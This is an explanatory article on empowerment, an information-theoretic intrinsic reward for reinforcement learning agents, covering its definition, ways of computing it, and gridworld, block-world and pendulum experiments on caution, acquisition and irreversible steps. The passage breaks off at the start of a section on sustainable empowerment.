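# Behavior of empowerment-maximizing reinforcement learning agents in experiments

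## What empowerment measures and how an agent maximizes it

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over what it will later perceive. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, and is measured in bits. An agent's empowerment is high when its possible actions lead to many outcomes that it could tell apart, and zero when they all lead to the same one. Researchers proposed the measure in 2005 as a possible general drive behind animal behavior. Since then, researchers have had simulated agents maximize it instead of performing a task, and recorded what the agents do.

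Much of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) sets out the standard vocabulary. At every time step, the program, called the *agent*, is in some *state*, picks an *action*, and receives a new state and a numerical *reward* from its environment. Its *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

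Designers normally reward an agent for doing a particular task, for example by giving it points for winning a game. Aubret and colleagues call such rewards extrinsic. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own situation and needs no task. The familiar example is curiosity, which rewards the agent for observations it failed to predict. Empowerment is also intrinsic, but it gives no reason to explore to an agent that perfectly understands its surroundings and has plenty it could do there. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore present it as a complement to curiosity in *Empowerment*, their long introduction to the measure.

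Many of the experiments take place in a gridworld, a board of square cells. In the typical version, described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), each cell is empty or holds a wall or some other object. The agent occupies one cell and moves left, right, up or down, staying put if something blocks the way. Gridworlds are crude, but they are small enough that anyone can count by hand every place the agent could reach, and empowerment depends mostly on that count.

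An agent rewarded only for its range of options should avoid pits, because nothing it does at the bottom of a pit makes any difference. It should also pick up keys, because a key opens rooms that were out of reach. The same drive might therefore make an agent both careful and acquisitive. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a paper on how to stop agents from causing collateral damage, warned of roughly this combination. It said that maximizing empowerment would encourage an agent to avoid irreversible side effects but would also give it a reason to interfere with its surroundings.

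*Caution* here means that an agent avoids losing its own future options, which includes staying out of traps: states, including death, from which it can reach few or no other states. It does not imply a dislike of risk as such or any consideration for the surroundings. A robot that knocks over a vase while avoiding a pit is cautious in this sense, provided the vase did not affect what the robot could do next. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) makes a similar distinction, noting that training methods that help an agent avoid getting trapped or damaged do not necessarily discourage it from damaging other things. *Acquisition* means that an agent takes objects or positions that enlarge its own future options, such as a key or a spot in the middle of a room.

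### The definition

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a quantity that could guide any organism or robot without a designer having to write a new goal for each. They noticed that quite different goods all provide more options. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Good players of the board game Othello seek mobility, the number of moves open to them. The researchers advised that an agent with no particular goal should keep its options open.

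Counting an agent's available actions does not measure its empowerment because, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in their companion paper, *Empowerment*, several actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. The measure also depends on what counts as a different result. Turning a page with the left hand brings the same page into view as turning it with the right, but the two feel different. The definition therefore needs a *sensor*, the part of the world's state in which differences count. Klyubin and colleagues tied the sensor to what the agent itself perceives. A person who can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result has gained no control in this sense, even if a neurosurgeon sees it happen.

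With those pieces in place the definition fits on one line:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, and A is a sequence of the agent's next n actions, where n is called the *horizon*. S′ is the sensor reading after those actions. The distribution p(a) gives the probability with which the agent might pick each sequence, and I is the mutual information between the actions and the reading.

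Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent is equally likely to take any of eight courses of action, and the final reading reveals which one it took, the mutual information is three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one case in eight. If the reading would have been the same whatever the agent did, the mutual information is zero. The formula is I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A), where A is the course of action, S′ is the final reading, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome in bits. The first term is large when the readings could vary widely, and the second is small when the actions determine the reading. For mutual information to be high, the agent needs a wide range of possible outcomes and reliable control over which one occurs.

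Taking the maximum over p(a), the distribution of actions, makes empowerment a channel capacity. A telephone line's capacity is the most information it can carry when the sender uses it as well as possible, and it stays the same even if the sender says nothing. In empowerment, the actions are the message, the world is the line, and the agent's later sensor is the receiver. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do from its current state, whatever it goes on to do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed and studying the shell that remains, with its limbs and senses.

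### Counting cells

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the maximum of I is the maximum of H(S′). Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and the action sequences can always be assigned probabilities in the calculation that make them so. The entropy of k equally likely outcomes is log₂ k, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach, as Salge and colleagues show in their introduction. These states form the *reachable set*.

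Klyubin and colleagues worked out in their first paper how many cells an agent can reach on an open grid if it can move in four directions or stay put and its sensor reads its position. In n steps, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which form a diamond. For a horizon of two steps, there are 13: the cell it stands on, the four neighbors, the four cells two steps away in a straight line and the four diagonal ones. Walls reduce the number of cells it can reach.

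| Where the agent stands | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Dead | 1 | 0 bits |

The last row depends on a modeling choice. Klyubin and colleagues proposed treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, which makes its empowerment log₂ 1, or zero. The designer doesn't have to add a penalty for dying, but does have to build the environment so that a dead agent's actions make no difference.

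In the same example, two steps with five choices each make 25 possible sequences, spread unevenly among the 13 reachable cells. Five of them end where the agent began, while only one ends two cells to the north. An agent that picked among the 25 at random would return to its starting cell a fifth of the time, and its actions would carry only 3.54 bits. To reach the maximum of 3.70, it has to choose a sequence less often when many others share its endpoint. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact rule, which weights each sequence by one over the number of sequences that share its endpoint, so that the agent reaches every cell equally often.

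The logarithm affects the balance between caution and acquisition. Each doubling of the reachable set adds one bit, whether the agent goes from one cell to two or from a thousand to two thousand. An agent in the open that doubles its 13 reachable cells gains one bit, while one that falls into a deadly pit loses all 3.70 bits. Gaining or losing a given number of cells therefore changes empowerment more when the agent can reach few cells than when it can reach many.

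### What noise does

Unreliable actions can reduce empowerment. Suppose an agent at a fork chooses the left or right branch, and its sensor reports which branch it ended up in. If its choice always takes effect, it has one bit of empowerment. If it slips into the other branch one time in ten, the number of reachable places is still two, but the sensor reading no longer identifies the choice with certainty. Given the choice, the remaining uncertainty about the reading is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. The capacity, and therefore the agent's empowerment, is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, almost half less than without slips.

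If the floor slips half the time, the agent's choice doesn't affect where it lands, and its empowerment is zero. If the floor slips every time, empowerment returns to one bit, because an agent that knows its choice is always reversed can choose the opposite branch. Empowerment depends on how well the agent can tell the consequences of its actions apart, so a control that always works backwards gives it as much empowerment as one that works normally.

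Noise therefore lowers an agent's empowerment, much as walls do. A room full of moving obstacles may have many possible futures, but they do not add to the agent's empowerment if chance, rather than the agent's actions, determines which one occurs.

### Potential and effective empowerment

The definition measures the most control an agent could exert from a state, which later writers call *potential empowerment*. They distinguish it from *effective empowerment*, the control that a given set of behaviors exerts when the agent carries them out from that state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker. At the top of a mountain, the hiker has high potential empowerment because there are many trails to choose from. Walking down the trails, a different one each time, demonstrates effective empowerment. An agent that maximizes potential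 empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there. It never needs to take any of the trails, so it may look as if it is doing nothing.

In the grid, an agent in an open cell has a potential empowerment of 3.70 bits at horizon two. If it has only learned to move up and down, it can reach five cells in two steps, so its effective empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, and equals it only if the agent's behaviors are the best possible.

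Ji and colleagues also let the agent choose among *skills* instead of fixed sequences of actions. A skill is one learned behavior from a set whose members lead to distinguishable outcomes, and it can react to events as it runs. In the original definition, the agent chooses a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without reacting to what happens, which control engineers call open loop. Salge and colleagues kept to this in 2013 because it makes the computation much easier, and they guessed that allowing feedback would change little in most settings. Ji and colleagues' formula is E(s) = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | s), where Z is the choice of skill, π is the policy that carries out the skills, and S₊ is a state from the agent's future. Instead of using a fixed horizon, the measure looks at the state after a random number of steps, with a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each one,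 so a discount factor γ of 0.9 corresponds to looking roughly ten steps ahead.

### From a value to behavior

Empowerment assigns a number to every state, so an agent needs a rule for using those numbers to choose actions. The simplest is a greedy rule, in which the agent takes the action whose possible next states have the highest average empowerment, weighted by how likely each state is. Klyubin and colleagues used this rule in 2008 for an agent that pushes a cart with a pole hinged on top. The agent looked one step ahead to find the next state and ten more steps to compute that state's empowerment.

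In a room of five by five cells, an agent following this rule moves from a corner to the center. With a horizon of two steps, it can reach 6 cells from the corner and 8 from either neighboring cell along the wall, so it moves to one of those. From there, another step along the wall would put 9 cells within reach and a step away from the wall 11, so it steps away from the wall. Its next move takes it to a cell with 12 within reach, and the one after that to the center, with 13. Every move from the center leads to a cell with 12, so the agent stays at the center, although the rule doesn't specify the center as a goal. If a cell on the way were a deadly pit, its empowerment would be zero and the agent would walk around it.

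An agent that maximizes expected empowerment will risk death if the other possible outcome is good enough, because the rule averages over outcomes. Suppose an agent in the open, with 13 reachable cells and 3.70 bits of empowerment, considers an action that kills it half the time and otherwise takes it somewhere with more options. The action raises its expected empowerment only if the better outcome is worth more than 7.40 bits. Because empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, that requires more than 169 cells, the square of 13.

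Greed has a well-known weakness. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, note that sometimes every action leads to a state worse than the present one, so the agent idles although a much better place lies a few steps off. The remedy is to treat empowerment as an ordinary reward and maximize its discounted sum over time:

choose the policy that maximizes the expected value of E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

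Suppose an agent is in a small chamber where its empowerment is 3 bits at each step. A narrow passage leads to a hall where its empowerment would be 3.70 bits, but the agent would spend two steps in the passage at 2.32 bits each. The greedy agent never enters the passage. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum enters it whenever γ is above about 0.70, because the gain in the hall then outweighs the loss in the passage. This formulation makes the agent look ahead in two separate ways. The horizon inside E determines how far ahead an option can be and still count, while the discount outside E determines how long the agent will accept having few options in order to have more later.

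Mohamed and Rezende, who used the greedy rule in their own experiments, list two other ways to use empowerment. One is to add the change in empowerment from one state to the next to another reward, to guide the agent. The other is to have the agent sample its actions from p(a), the distribution that achieves the maximum. This spreads the agent evenly over the states it can reach, so it keeps exploring. Salge and colleagues warn against confusing this distribution with the policy of an empowerment-maximizing agent, which uses p(a) to calculate how much it could do from a state, and then acts to reach states where it could do more.

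### Ways of computing it

The capacity is hard to compute outside toy examples, and the way a researcher handles this affects how large the agent's environment can be. Most of the experiments use one of four approaches.

When an agent knows how its world works and the world is small, it can compute empowerment by enumerating every action sequence. If outcomes are certain, it counts the distinct endpoints. If they are not, it uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method from the 1970s. The algorithm starts by giving all sequences equal probability. It then measures how far the outcomes of each sequence differ from the average outcome, raises the probability of the distinctive sequences, lowers that of the rest, and repeats until the estimate settles. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) reports that this took three or four rounds in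 a gridworld with four rooms. However, the number of sequences grows quickly with the horizon. Cells in the middle of those rooms allowed nine actions, which makes 59,049 sequences at a horizon of five, and each extra step multiplies that number by nine. The number of states grows just as fast when there are objects to move around. Enumeration is impossible in worlds with continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) notes that the capacity of a continuous channel is unknown except in a few special cases, such as a linear channel with Gaussian noise. Some work on physical control approximates the dynamics by a channel of that kind.

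In 2014 Salge and colleagues put an agent with twelve actions into a world of blocks and gave it a horizon of 15 steps, which allows about 15 quadrillion action sequences. They sampled 1,000 sequences at random, counted the different positions in which the agent ended up, and took the logarithm of that count. This works in a deterministic world because one visit proves that a position is reachable, but it tends to underestimate empowerment because it misses rare outcomes. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and 91 percent of the sequences lead to one of them while 1 percent lead to each of the other nine. By their approximation, 100 samples will find fewer than seven of the ten, giving an estimate of about 2.7 bits when the true value is 3.3. As a result, the agent prefers places whose options are easy to find by random sampling. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage because an option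 that can be reached in many ways is harder to lose. They also found that the randomness helped get a greedy agent moving when it would otherwise stay idle.

Mohamed and Rezende replaced counting with a variational bound estimated by neural networks. One network proposes action sequences, and another, the decoder, predicts which actions the agent took from the states before and after. Accurate predictions mean that the actions had distinguishable effects. Mutual information also equals H(A) − H(A | S′), the uncertainty about the actions minus the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known. An imperfect decoder can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so the result is a lower bound on the mutual information for the proposed actions, and it is exact when the decoder is perfect. The method needs no model of the world and can work from images. Mohamed and Rezende compared it with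 Blahut–Arimoto on static gridworlds of up to 400 states and found that empowerment peaked in the same places. In a two-room world, the estimated and exact values correlated almost perfectly. They used a horizon of five steps throughout.

The most recent approach starts from effective empowerment. The agent first learns a set of skills, and a classifier predicts which skill it is using from the states it passes through. The more accurate the classifier, the more information those states carry about the skill. Averaging the classifier's score over many skills gives a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the starting state. A separate policy then uses that estimate as its reward and moves the agent to states where the estimate is high. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) built their method, SEE, this way in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. They argue that earlier deep-learning estimators, including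 Mohamed and Rezende's, never became stable methods for large worlds, and that Blahut–Arimoto cannot give exact answers there.

The drawback of using learned skills is that the empowerment estimate depends on which skills the agent has learned. The estimate for a workshop full of tools will be low until the agent has learned to use some of them. The agent therefore goes where it already knows how to do many things, and its preferred places change as its skills improve. Two agents in the same world can favor different places because they have practiced different things. This doesn't happen with exact enumeration, where the rules of the world, the sensor and the horizon fix the value of a state from the start.

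## Avoiding death, traps and loss of balance

A dead agent has zero empowerment because all its actions have the same outcome, so an agent that maximizes empowerment needs no separate penalty for dying. A living agent stuck at the bottom of a narrow shaft also has zero empowerment if its sensor reads only its position.

Death also lowers the empowerment of the states that come before it. Suppose an agent has 125 possible action sequences, each with a different outcome, which gives it 6.97 bits of empowerment. It then moves to a state where 100 of those sequences end in the same fatal fall. Only 26 distinct outcomes remain, the fall and the 25 others, so its empowerment drops to 4.70 bits. More sequences end in the fall as the agent gets closer to the edge, so even an agent that compares only its next possible states can detect the decline and turn back.

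Whether an agent avoids death depends on what the simulation does after the agent dies. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) computed the empowerment of a taxi carrying a passenger around a five-by-five grid. Delivering the passenger ended the round and returned the taxi to the middle of the grid, where it had more room to move, and this made the destination more attractive. If dying triggered the same kind of reset, an agent could come to prefer it to sitting in a corner.

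### Spreading lava

In 2014, Salge and colleagues placed an agent in a block world with spreading lava. The world was 8 blocks long, 3 wide and 7 high, with earth filling the lowest four layers. The agent started in one corner and a block of lava in another, above the ground. Every fifth turn, the lava spread into empty neighboring blocks, downward where it could and sideways where earth lay beneath it. Contact with lava on any side killed the agent, after which its commands to move had no effect.

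On each turn the agent could walk in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or wait. It scored each action by the number of different positions it reached in 1,000 simulated random sequences of 15 further steps. The simulation was exact, so it correctly predicted how the lava would move. No agent died in the roughly 50 runs that Salge and colleagues watched.

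The researchers plotted the score of every action at each turn for three of the runs. At first the agent walks toward the middle of the board. The scores are then so close, at 55 to 65 positions, that random variation in the sampling can decide which action scores highest. The agent digs, wanders and puts down blocks, and the lava has little effect on what it does. Around turn 10 the scores begin to fall, and the agent starts to react.

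The agent reacts late because it samples futures only 15 steps ahead and responds to the lava only when it restricts those futures. At the start, 15 steps cover three advances of the lava, which leave most of the board free of lava. By turn 10, the simulated futures run to turn 25 and include five advances, enough for the lava to reach the middle of a board eight blocks long.

The most common response was to build an island. The agent put a block down at the level of the lava and stepped onto it. If other blocks already stood nearby, it might connect them with small bridges. Some islands were a single block, on which the agent then did nothing. In the plotted run, the agent finished its island around turn 40. After that, the scores split into separate groups, and fatal actions such as stepping off the island scored clearly lower than the rest.

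The next most common response was to go underground. The agent dug a hole, sealed the top with a block and hollowed out a network of tunnels. Just after it dropped into the cave, every action scored very low, but the scores recovered as it dug. It could eventually reach more positions than the agent on the island. On some turns one action scored zero because it would have removed part of the ceiling and let the lava in, and the agent never chose that action.

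Other agents stopped the lava. Lava did not spread sideways from a block that had lava beneath it, so a hole in its path worked as a drain. An agent that had happened to leave blocks or holes in useful places could complete a barrier by adding a few more. In the plotted run, the agent did this around turn 30 and kept a small area free of lava.

All the agents ran the same program and started in the same world. Random sampling led them to arrange the blocks differently in the early turns, and the arrangement when the lava arrived largely determined how each agent dealt with it.

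Salge and colleagues concede that an agent with a large penalty for touching lava would probably have avoided it too. They were more interested in how maximizing empowerment also led the agent to dig tunnels and, in another world, bridge a stream of lava. A designer using ordinary rewards would have had to reward each of these behaviors separately. The experiment was a fairly easy test of survival, though, because the lava was slow, a useful defense took only a few moves, and the agent could simulate the future perfectly.

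The scoring rule counts the positions where the agent might end up, even if it would be dead there. A fatal sequence of actions therefore adds to the count if no other sequence ends in the same position. Under this rule, the agent avoids death only because staying alive would let it reach more positions.

### Lava and a predator in later experiments

Mohamed and Rezende tried similar tests in 2015 with an agent that saw its world only as an image and had a horizon of five steps. In one test, lava flowed from the bottom of a maze and eventually filled it. The agent could save itself only by building a wall across the entrance to a corridor. It did so by taking, at each step, whichever of nine actions led to the highest expected empowerment. In another test, an agent in a single corridor laid bricks that held back the lava.

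In another experiment, a predator chased the agent. Both were balls rolling on a surface in a physics simulation, and the agent received their positions and movements instead of an image. Its actions were pushes of varying strength and direction. Empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape.

In these tests, lava and capture reset the agent instead of killing it, and after a capture it reappeared at a random location. Capture still reduces the agent's empowerment, because its actions have no influence over where it reappears. Two action sequences that both end in capture lead to the same distribution of locations, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome which one the agent chose.

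The evidence for these behaviors consists of example runs, without survival rates. The runs show that an agent can learn from images to protect itself, but not how often it succeeds.

### Balancing without a reward for it

Losing balance can be much like dying, since many actions stop having any effect. Balancing tasks are standard tests for controllers, and the designer normally rewards the controller for staying upright. Jung and colleagues instead used empowerment in three such tasks.

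The first was a pendulum, a rod with a motor at one end. It started hanging straight down, and the motor was too weak to lift it directly. Holding it horizontal takes 9.81 newton-meters of torque, and the motor could supply only 5. To reach the top, the agent had to swing the rod back and forth to build up speed.

In the second task, a bicycle moved at constant speed while its rider shifted weight or turned the handlebar. The bicycle counted as fallen if it leaned more than 12 degrees. After that, no action had any effect, so its empowerment was zero. The third task used the acrobot, which consists of two rods joined end to end. It resembles a gymnast who hangs from a bar and can push only at the hips.

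In worlds like these, angles and speeds vary continuously, so two slightly different pushes lead to slightly different outcomes. If every difference counted, every sequence of actions would have its own outcome and empowerment would be at its maximum everywhere. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues added random noise to the outcomes, so that two outcomes could be distinguished only if they were far enough apart.

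| Task | Actions per step | Horizon | Possible sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 3 steps | 125 | Swung up and stayed balanced in a 20-second run |
| Bicycle | 5 | 3 steps | 125 | Stayed up for 20 seconds from many starting positions |
| Acrobot | 3 | 5 steps | 243 | Swung up and held a handstand |

For comparison, Jung and colleagues computed the best behavior for an agent whose goal was to get the pendulum to the top as fast as possible. The empowerment agent behaved almost the same way, although it had no such goal and its horizon covered only 0.6 seconds.

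The researchers started the bicycle from 143 combinations of lean and sideways roll. Many of the failures were unavoidable because the bicycle was already leaning heavily to one side and rolling further that way. One avoidable failure came from errors in the empowerment estimate and disappeared when the researchers used more samples.

The acrobot had more help, because Jung and colleagues gave it a ready-made balancing controller as a third action. Its other two actions were full pushes in opposite directions, which are enough to swing it up but not to hold a handstand. The controller works only very close to the handstand, so the agent still had to get there and choose when to use it, but it did not have to work out how to balance.

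### Why the upright position gives the most control

Empowerment-maximizing agents seek out a pendulum's upright position even though it is unstable. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* attributes this to gravity, which helps the agent reach other states from there. Gravity pulls a hanging pendulum back when the agent pushes it, but moves an upright one further in the direction of the push.

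The size of the effect follows from the equations of motion. Take a pendulum one meter long with a mass of one kilogram, as in Jung and colleagues' experiment, and ignore friction. Let θ be a small angle from the vertical, θ″ its acceleration and u the motor's torque:

near the top: θ″ = 9.81 θ + u

near the bottom: θ″ = −9.81 θ + u

Gravity pulls an upright pendulum further from the vertical once it tips, but pulls a hanging one back. If the motor applies 0.1 newton-meters for one second, a hanging pendulum moves 1.2 degrees and an upright one moves 6.1 degrees. The same range of pushes therefore produces a range of outcomes about five times as wide when the pendulum is upright. If the noise is small and equal in both positions, this adds about 2.4 bits of empowerment.

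The agent can also keep the pendulum upright by correcting each small movement as it begins. The pendulum can stay at the top or fall to either side, but from the bottom it needs several swings to get near the top.

An agent can therefore balance something to survive, to gain control, or both. The bicycle starts upright, and the agent keeps it up because it would lose its control if the bicycle fell. The pendulum starts out hanging, where there is no such danger, so an agent concerned only with avoiding losses could leave it there. The empowerment agent swings it upright, even though holding it there takes constant correction, because the agent's pushes have larger effects in that position.

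The calculation assumes that noise enters only at the end, when the agent reads the outcome. Random jolts during the movement also matter, because the instability at the top magnifies them along with the agent's pushes. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) included such jolts in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* and note that this noise rescales the empowerment values and changes the agent's behavior. Their pendulum still reached the top, after about 13 seconds with one version of the measure and 10 seconds with two others. Torques far below 1 newton-meter then kept it there.

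### Learning to balance without knowing the physics

An agent outside a simulation would have to learn how its body moves. Jung and colleagues tested this kind of learning on the pendulum, with an agent that started with no knowledge of the physics and practiced in episodes of 500 steps. Its behavior settled after 3 episodes. They compared it with RMAX, a standard algorithm that also learns a model of its world but works toward an explicit goal, here getting the pendulum to the top quickly. RMAX took 23 to 165 episodes to settle, depending on how finely it divided the possible states, but ended up somewhat better at that goal than the empowerment-maximizing agent.

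Part of the difference in speed came from how the two agents learned their models, not from empowerment. The empowerment agent used a method that generalizes from a few examples to similar states, while RMAX had to try every action in essentially every cell of a grid.

In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) also tested a two-legged walker with 24 sensor readings. The walker's standard reward encourages forward movement and penalizes falling, tilting the head and using too much force. They instead used only empowerment, with a model of the walker's movements learned from data, and the walker learned to balance. After a fall it could still move its legs, but this had no other effect, so its empowerment was low. Karl and colleagues illustrate the result with snapshots and do not measure how long the walker stayed up.

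Two of their other experiments used balls in a box whose walls absorbed any push toward them. A single ball tended to get stuck at the walls under random control but stayed away from them under the empowerment policy. Four balls sharing the box under this policy also avoided the walls and were less likely to bump into one another.

The reliability of these early methods is less clear. Karl and colleagues report that their agent reliably swung the pendulum up. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* compared a new method with Karl and colleagues' and Mohamed and Rezende's, and only the new one consistently balanced the pendulum. The results may differ because Karl and colleagues had given their agent the pendulum's exact equations.

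The new method also learned to swing up and balance a pendulum from images. On a cart with a pole attached, it did about as well as agents given an explicit reward for keeping the pole upright. With a horizon of 64 steps, it kept a one-legged hopper standing in a 200-step test, while a hopper that acted at random fell over.

These successes did not carry over to more complicated bodies. In 2026 Ji and colleagues tried the new method and Mohamed and Rezende's on a simulated ant with many joints, and the ant barely moved with either. The methods had failed to find the states with more empowerment, so the ant's stillness was not a sign of caution. Ji and colleagues' method, SEE, got the ant to walk away from the walls, and in the game Crafter it produced agents that dodged and killed enemies.

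SEE counts skills, which can react to events, while most of the earlier methods count fixed sequences of actions. Ji and colleagues cite Tiomkin, Salge and Polani's *Process Empowerment for Robust Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) as another work that uses this closed-loop form of empowerment.

Feedback is especially important for balancing. If a jolt moves the one-meter pendulum one degree away from upright and nothing corrects it, the angle grows to about 11 degrees within a second. A sequence of pushes chosen in advance cannot correct for an unpredicted jolt, but a skill that reacts to it can. So with random jolts, a measure based on fixed sequences understates how much control an agent with feedback has near upright.

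In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extended empowerment to groups, including two agents joined by a tendon, and observed characteristic forms of group organization.

### How far the agent's caution reaches

An empowerment-maximizing agent can avoid only the losses it foresees, so its caution depends on its horizon and its model of the world. Salge and colleagues' agents might have responded too late if the lava had spread faster or if a defense had taken more than 15 steps to build.

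Researchers usually choose a horizon that suits the task. Jung and colleagues used trial and error to look for the shortest horizon that produced the behavior they wanted and to set the amount of noise. Almost all outcomes count as different when there is too little noise, and the agent cannot tell the effects of its actions apart when there is too much. Their results show that empowerment can lead to balancing under suitable settings, but an agent in an unfamiliar world would not have someone to tune them.

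Jung and colleagues point out that all their tasks were about staying "alive," which suits empowerment well. If the task had been to hold the pendulum at a slant, the agent would still have swung it upright.

The agent can also mistake a lack of space for danger. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* describes a box whose two halves are connected by a narrow tunnel close to the agent's goal and a wider one farther away. The researchers added empowerment to the agent's reward for reaching the goal, and report that the resulting agents differed in their attention to safety. But nothing in the narrow tunnel could harm the agent, since bumping into a wall only stopped it from moving as far as it intended. The narrow tunnel counted as less safe because the agent had fewer places to go. An open field would have counted as safe even if it contained a hazard beyond the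 empowerment horizon.

Salge and colleagues warn that the outcomes of actions in an unexplored place may look random to an agent that has not yet learned how the place works. The agent would then avoid it, even if it offered many options.

The less certain Jung and colleagues' learning agent was about an action's result, the closer it moved that action's score to the maximum of log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits. This made it explore, which was safe because a simulated pendulum cannot be harmed. Near an unfamiliar cliff, the same rule could lead an agent to step over the edge because it did not know what would happen.

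## Irreversible steps and damage to the surroundings

An agent can lose some of its options, take a step it cannot undo, or permanently change the world. These often, but not always, happen together. An agent that walks into a corner has fewer cells within reach, but it can walk out again. If it jumps off a low wall into a large courtyard, it may be unable to climb back, yet it has more room than before. If it smashes a vase while crossing a room, the damage is permanent, but the agent can still go everywhere it could before. When the sensor reads only position, empowerment falls only in the corner example. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore avoids one-way steps and lasting damage only where they reduce its own options.

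### One controller in three bodies

In their 2014 block world, Salge and colleagues gave the same controller three bodies. One could climb a single block, one could not climb, and one could fly up and down and never fell. The world was 3 blocks long, 3 wide and 8 high, with earth filling the lowest five layers, and the agent started on the surface in the middle. Each agent acted for 1,000 turns, handling blocks and scoring its actions as in the spreading-lava runs.

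The agent that could not climb usually stayed on the surface and did not dig, because it would have been unable to get out of a hole and would have had fewer positions within reach. The score had no separate term for preserving the surroundings or avoiding irreversible steps, although an observer might infer either motive from this behavior. While the agent stayed on the nine surface cells, its score included most of the underground positions because it could have dug to them.

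The flying agent could always leave a hole, so it had no reason to avoid digging. Earth only took up space that the agent could have moved through, and the low ceiling kept it from finding more space above. It repeatedly picked up a block, moved down into the gap and destroyed the block, which reliably cleared the central column. It often left the corners standing, because clearing them would have gained it little and required leaving the middle. Its score rose as it destroyed blocks, and the destruction was permanent because no action in this world creates blocks.

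The climbing agent's behavior varied most. It usually dug a pit first and then stacked the blocks into staircases to the upper levels. The pit usually served as a staircase too. In one typical run, the number of reachable positions rose until about turn 700, when the agent settled at the top of its stairs. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013) had already reported a climbing agent that built stairs within about 100 steps in a slightly taller world. An agent that acted at random in that world left the earth almost untouched.

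Salge and Polani pointed out that a staircase, unlike a good position in a maze, keeps its value if a similar agent replaces the one that built it. They suggested that a group of such agents might rebuild a world to their common benefit, as insects build a hive. In the 2014 experiment, this benefit depended heavily on the agents having similar bodies. At each turn, Salge and colleagues estimated how many positions the other two bodies could have reached from the agent's place. The climber's finished staircase offered the other bodies less than it offered the climber, and the flyer's excavation also suited the other two badly. While the climber was building, the estimates for the other bodies swung widely. The structure happened to suit the flyer well between turns 500 and 600, but most of the time it did not. The agent that could not climb changed its world little. The climber and the flyer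 would have had fewer options there than in the worlds they had rebuilt for themselves, but more than the agent that lived there.

### A ledge with no way back

The agent that could not climb stayed on the surface because it would have had fewer options at the bottom of a hole. When there are more options at the bottom, an agent following the same rule goes down. Suppose a three-cell ledge runs along the edge of a wide floor. The agent senses its position, can move in four directions or stay put, and has a horizon of three steps. It can step off the ledge at any point but cannot climb back up.

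From any cell on the ledge, the agent can reach 12 cells, three on the ledge and nine on the floor, so its empowerment is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. From the floor just below, with the ledge as a wall behind it, the agent can reach 16 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4.00 bits. A greedy agent therefore steps off the ledge. It then walks away from the wall, and the number of cells it can reach rises to 21, then 24 and finally 25. Its empowerment only increases, even though it can never return to the ledge.

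An agent with a short horizon can overlook a much larger loss. If a narrow passage led from one end of the ledge to a large building, it would add at most three cells to the count, for a total of at most 15. That is still fewer than the 16 below, so the greedy agent would give up the whole building. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes more generally that empowerment misses important non-local information about an agent's control over its environment.

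One fix is to count only the states from which the agent can return. On the ledge, this removes all nine floor cells and leaves three states, or 1.58 bits. On the floor, the agent can retrace all its steps, so the count remains 16.

| What the agent counts | On the ledge | On the floor below | Gain from dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells within three steps | 12 (3.58 bits) | 16 (4.00 bits) | 0.42 bits |
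| Only cells from which it can return within three steps | 3 (1.58 bits) | 16 (4.00 bits) | 2.42 bits |

The fix makes dropping to the floor more attractive to the agent. It scores each position by how much the agent can undo from there, and the floor scores highly. It applies no penalty for the drop itself, which the agent cannot undo.

### Sustainable empowerment

This repair already exists under the name of sustainable empowerment. Kim and Polani (2009), in *Exploring Empowerment as a Basis for Quantifying Sustainability*, define it for worlds without chance:

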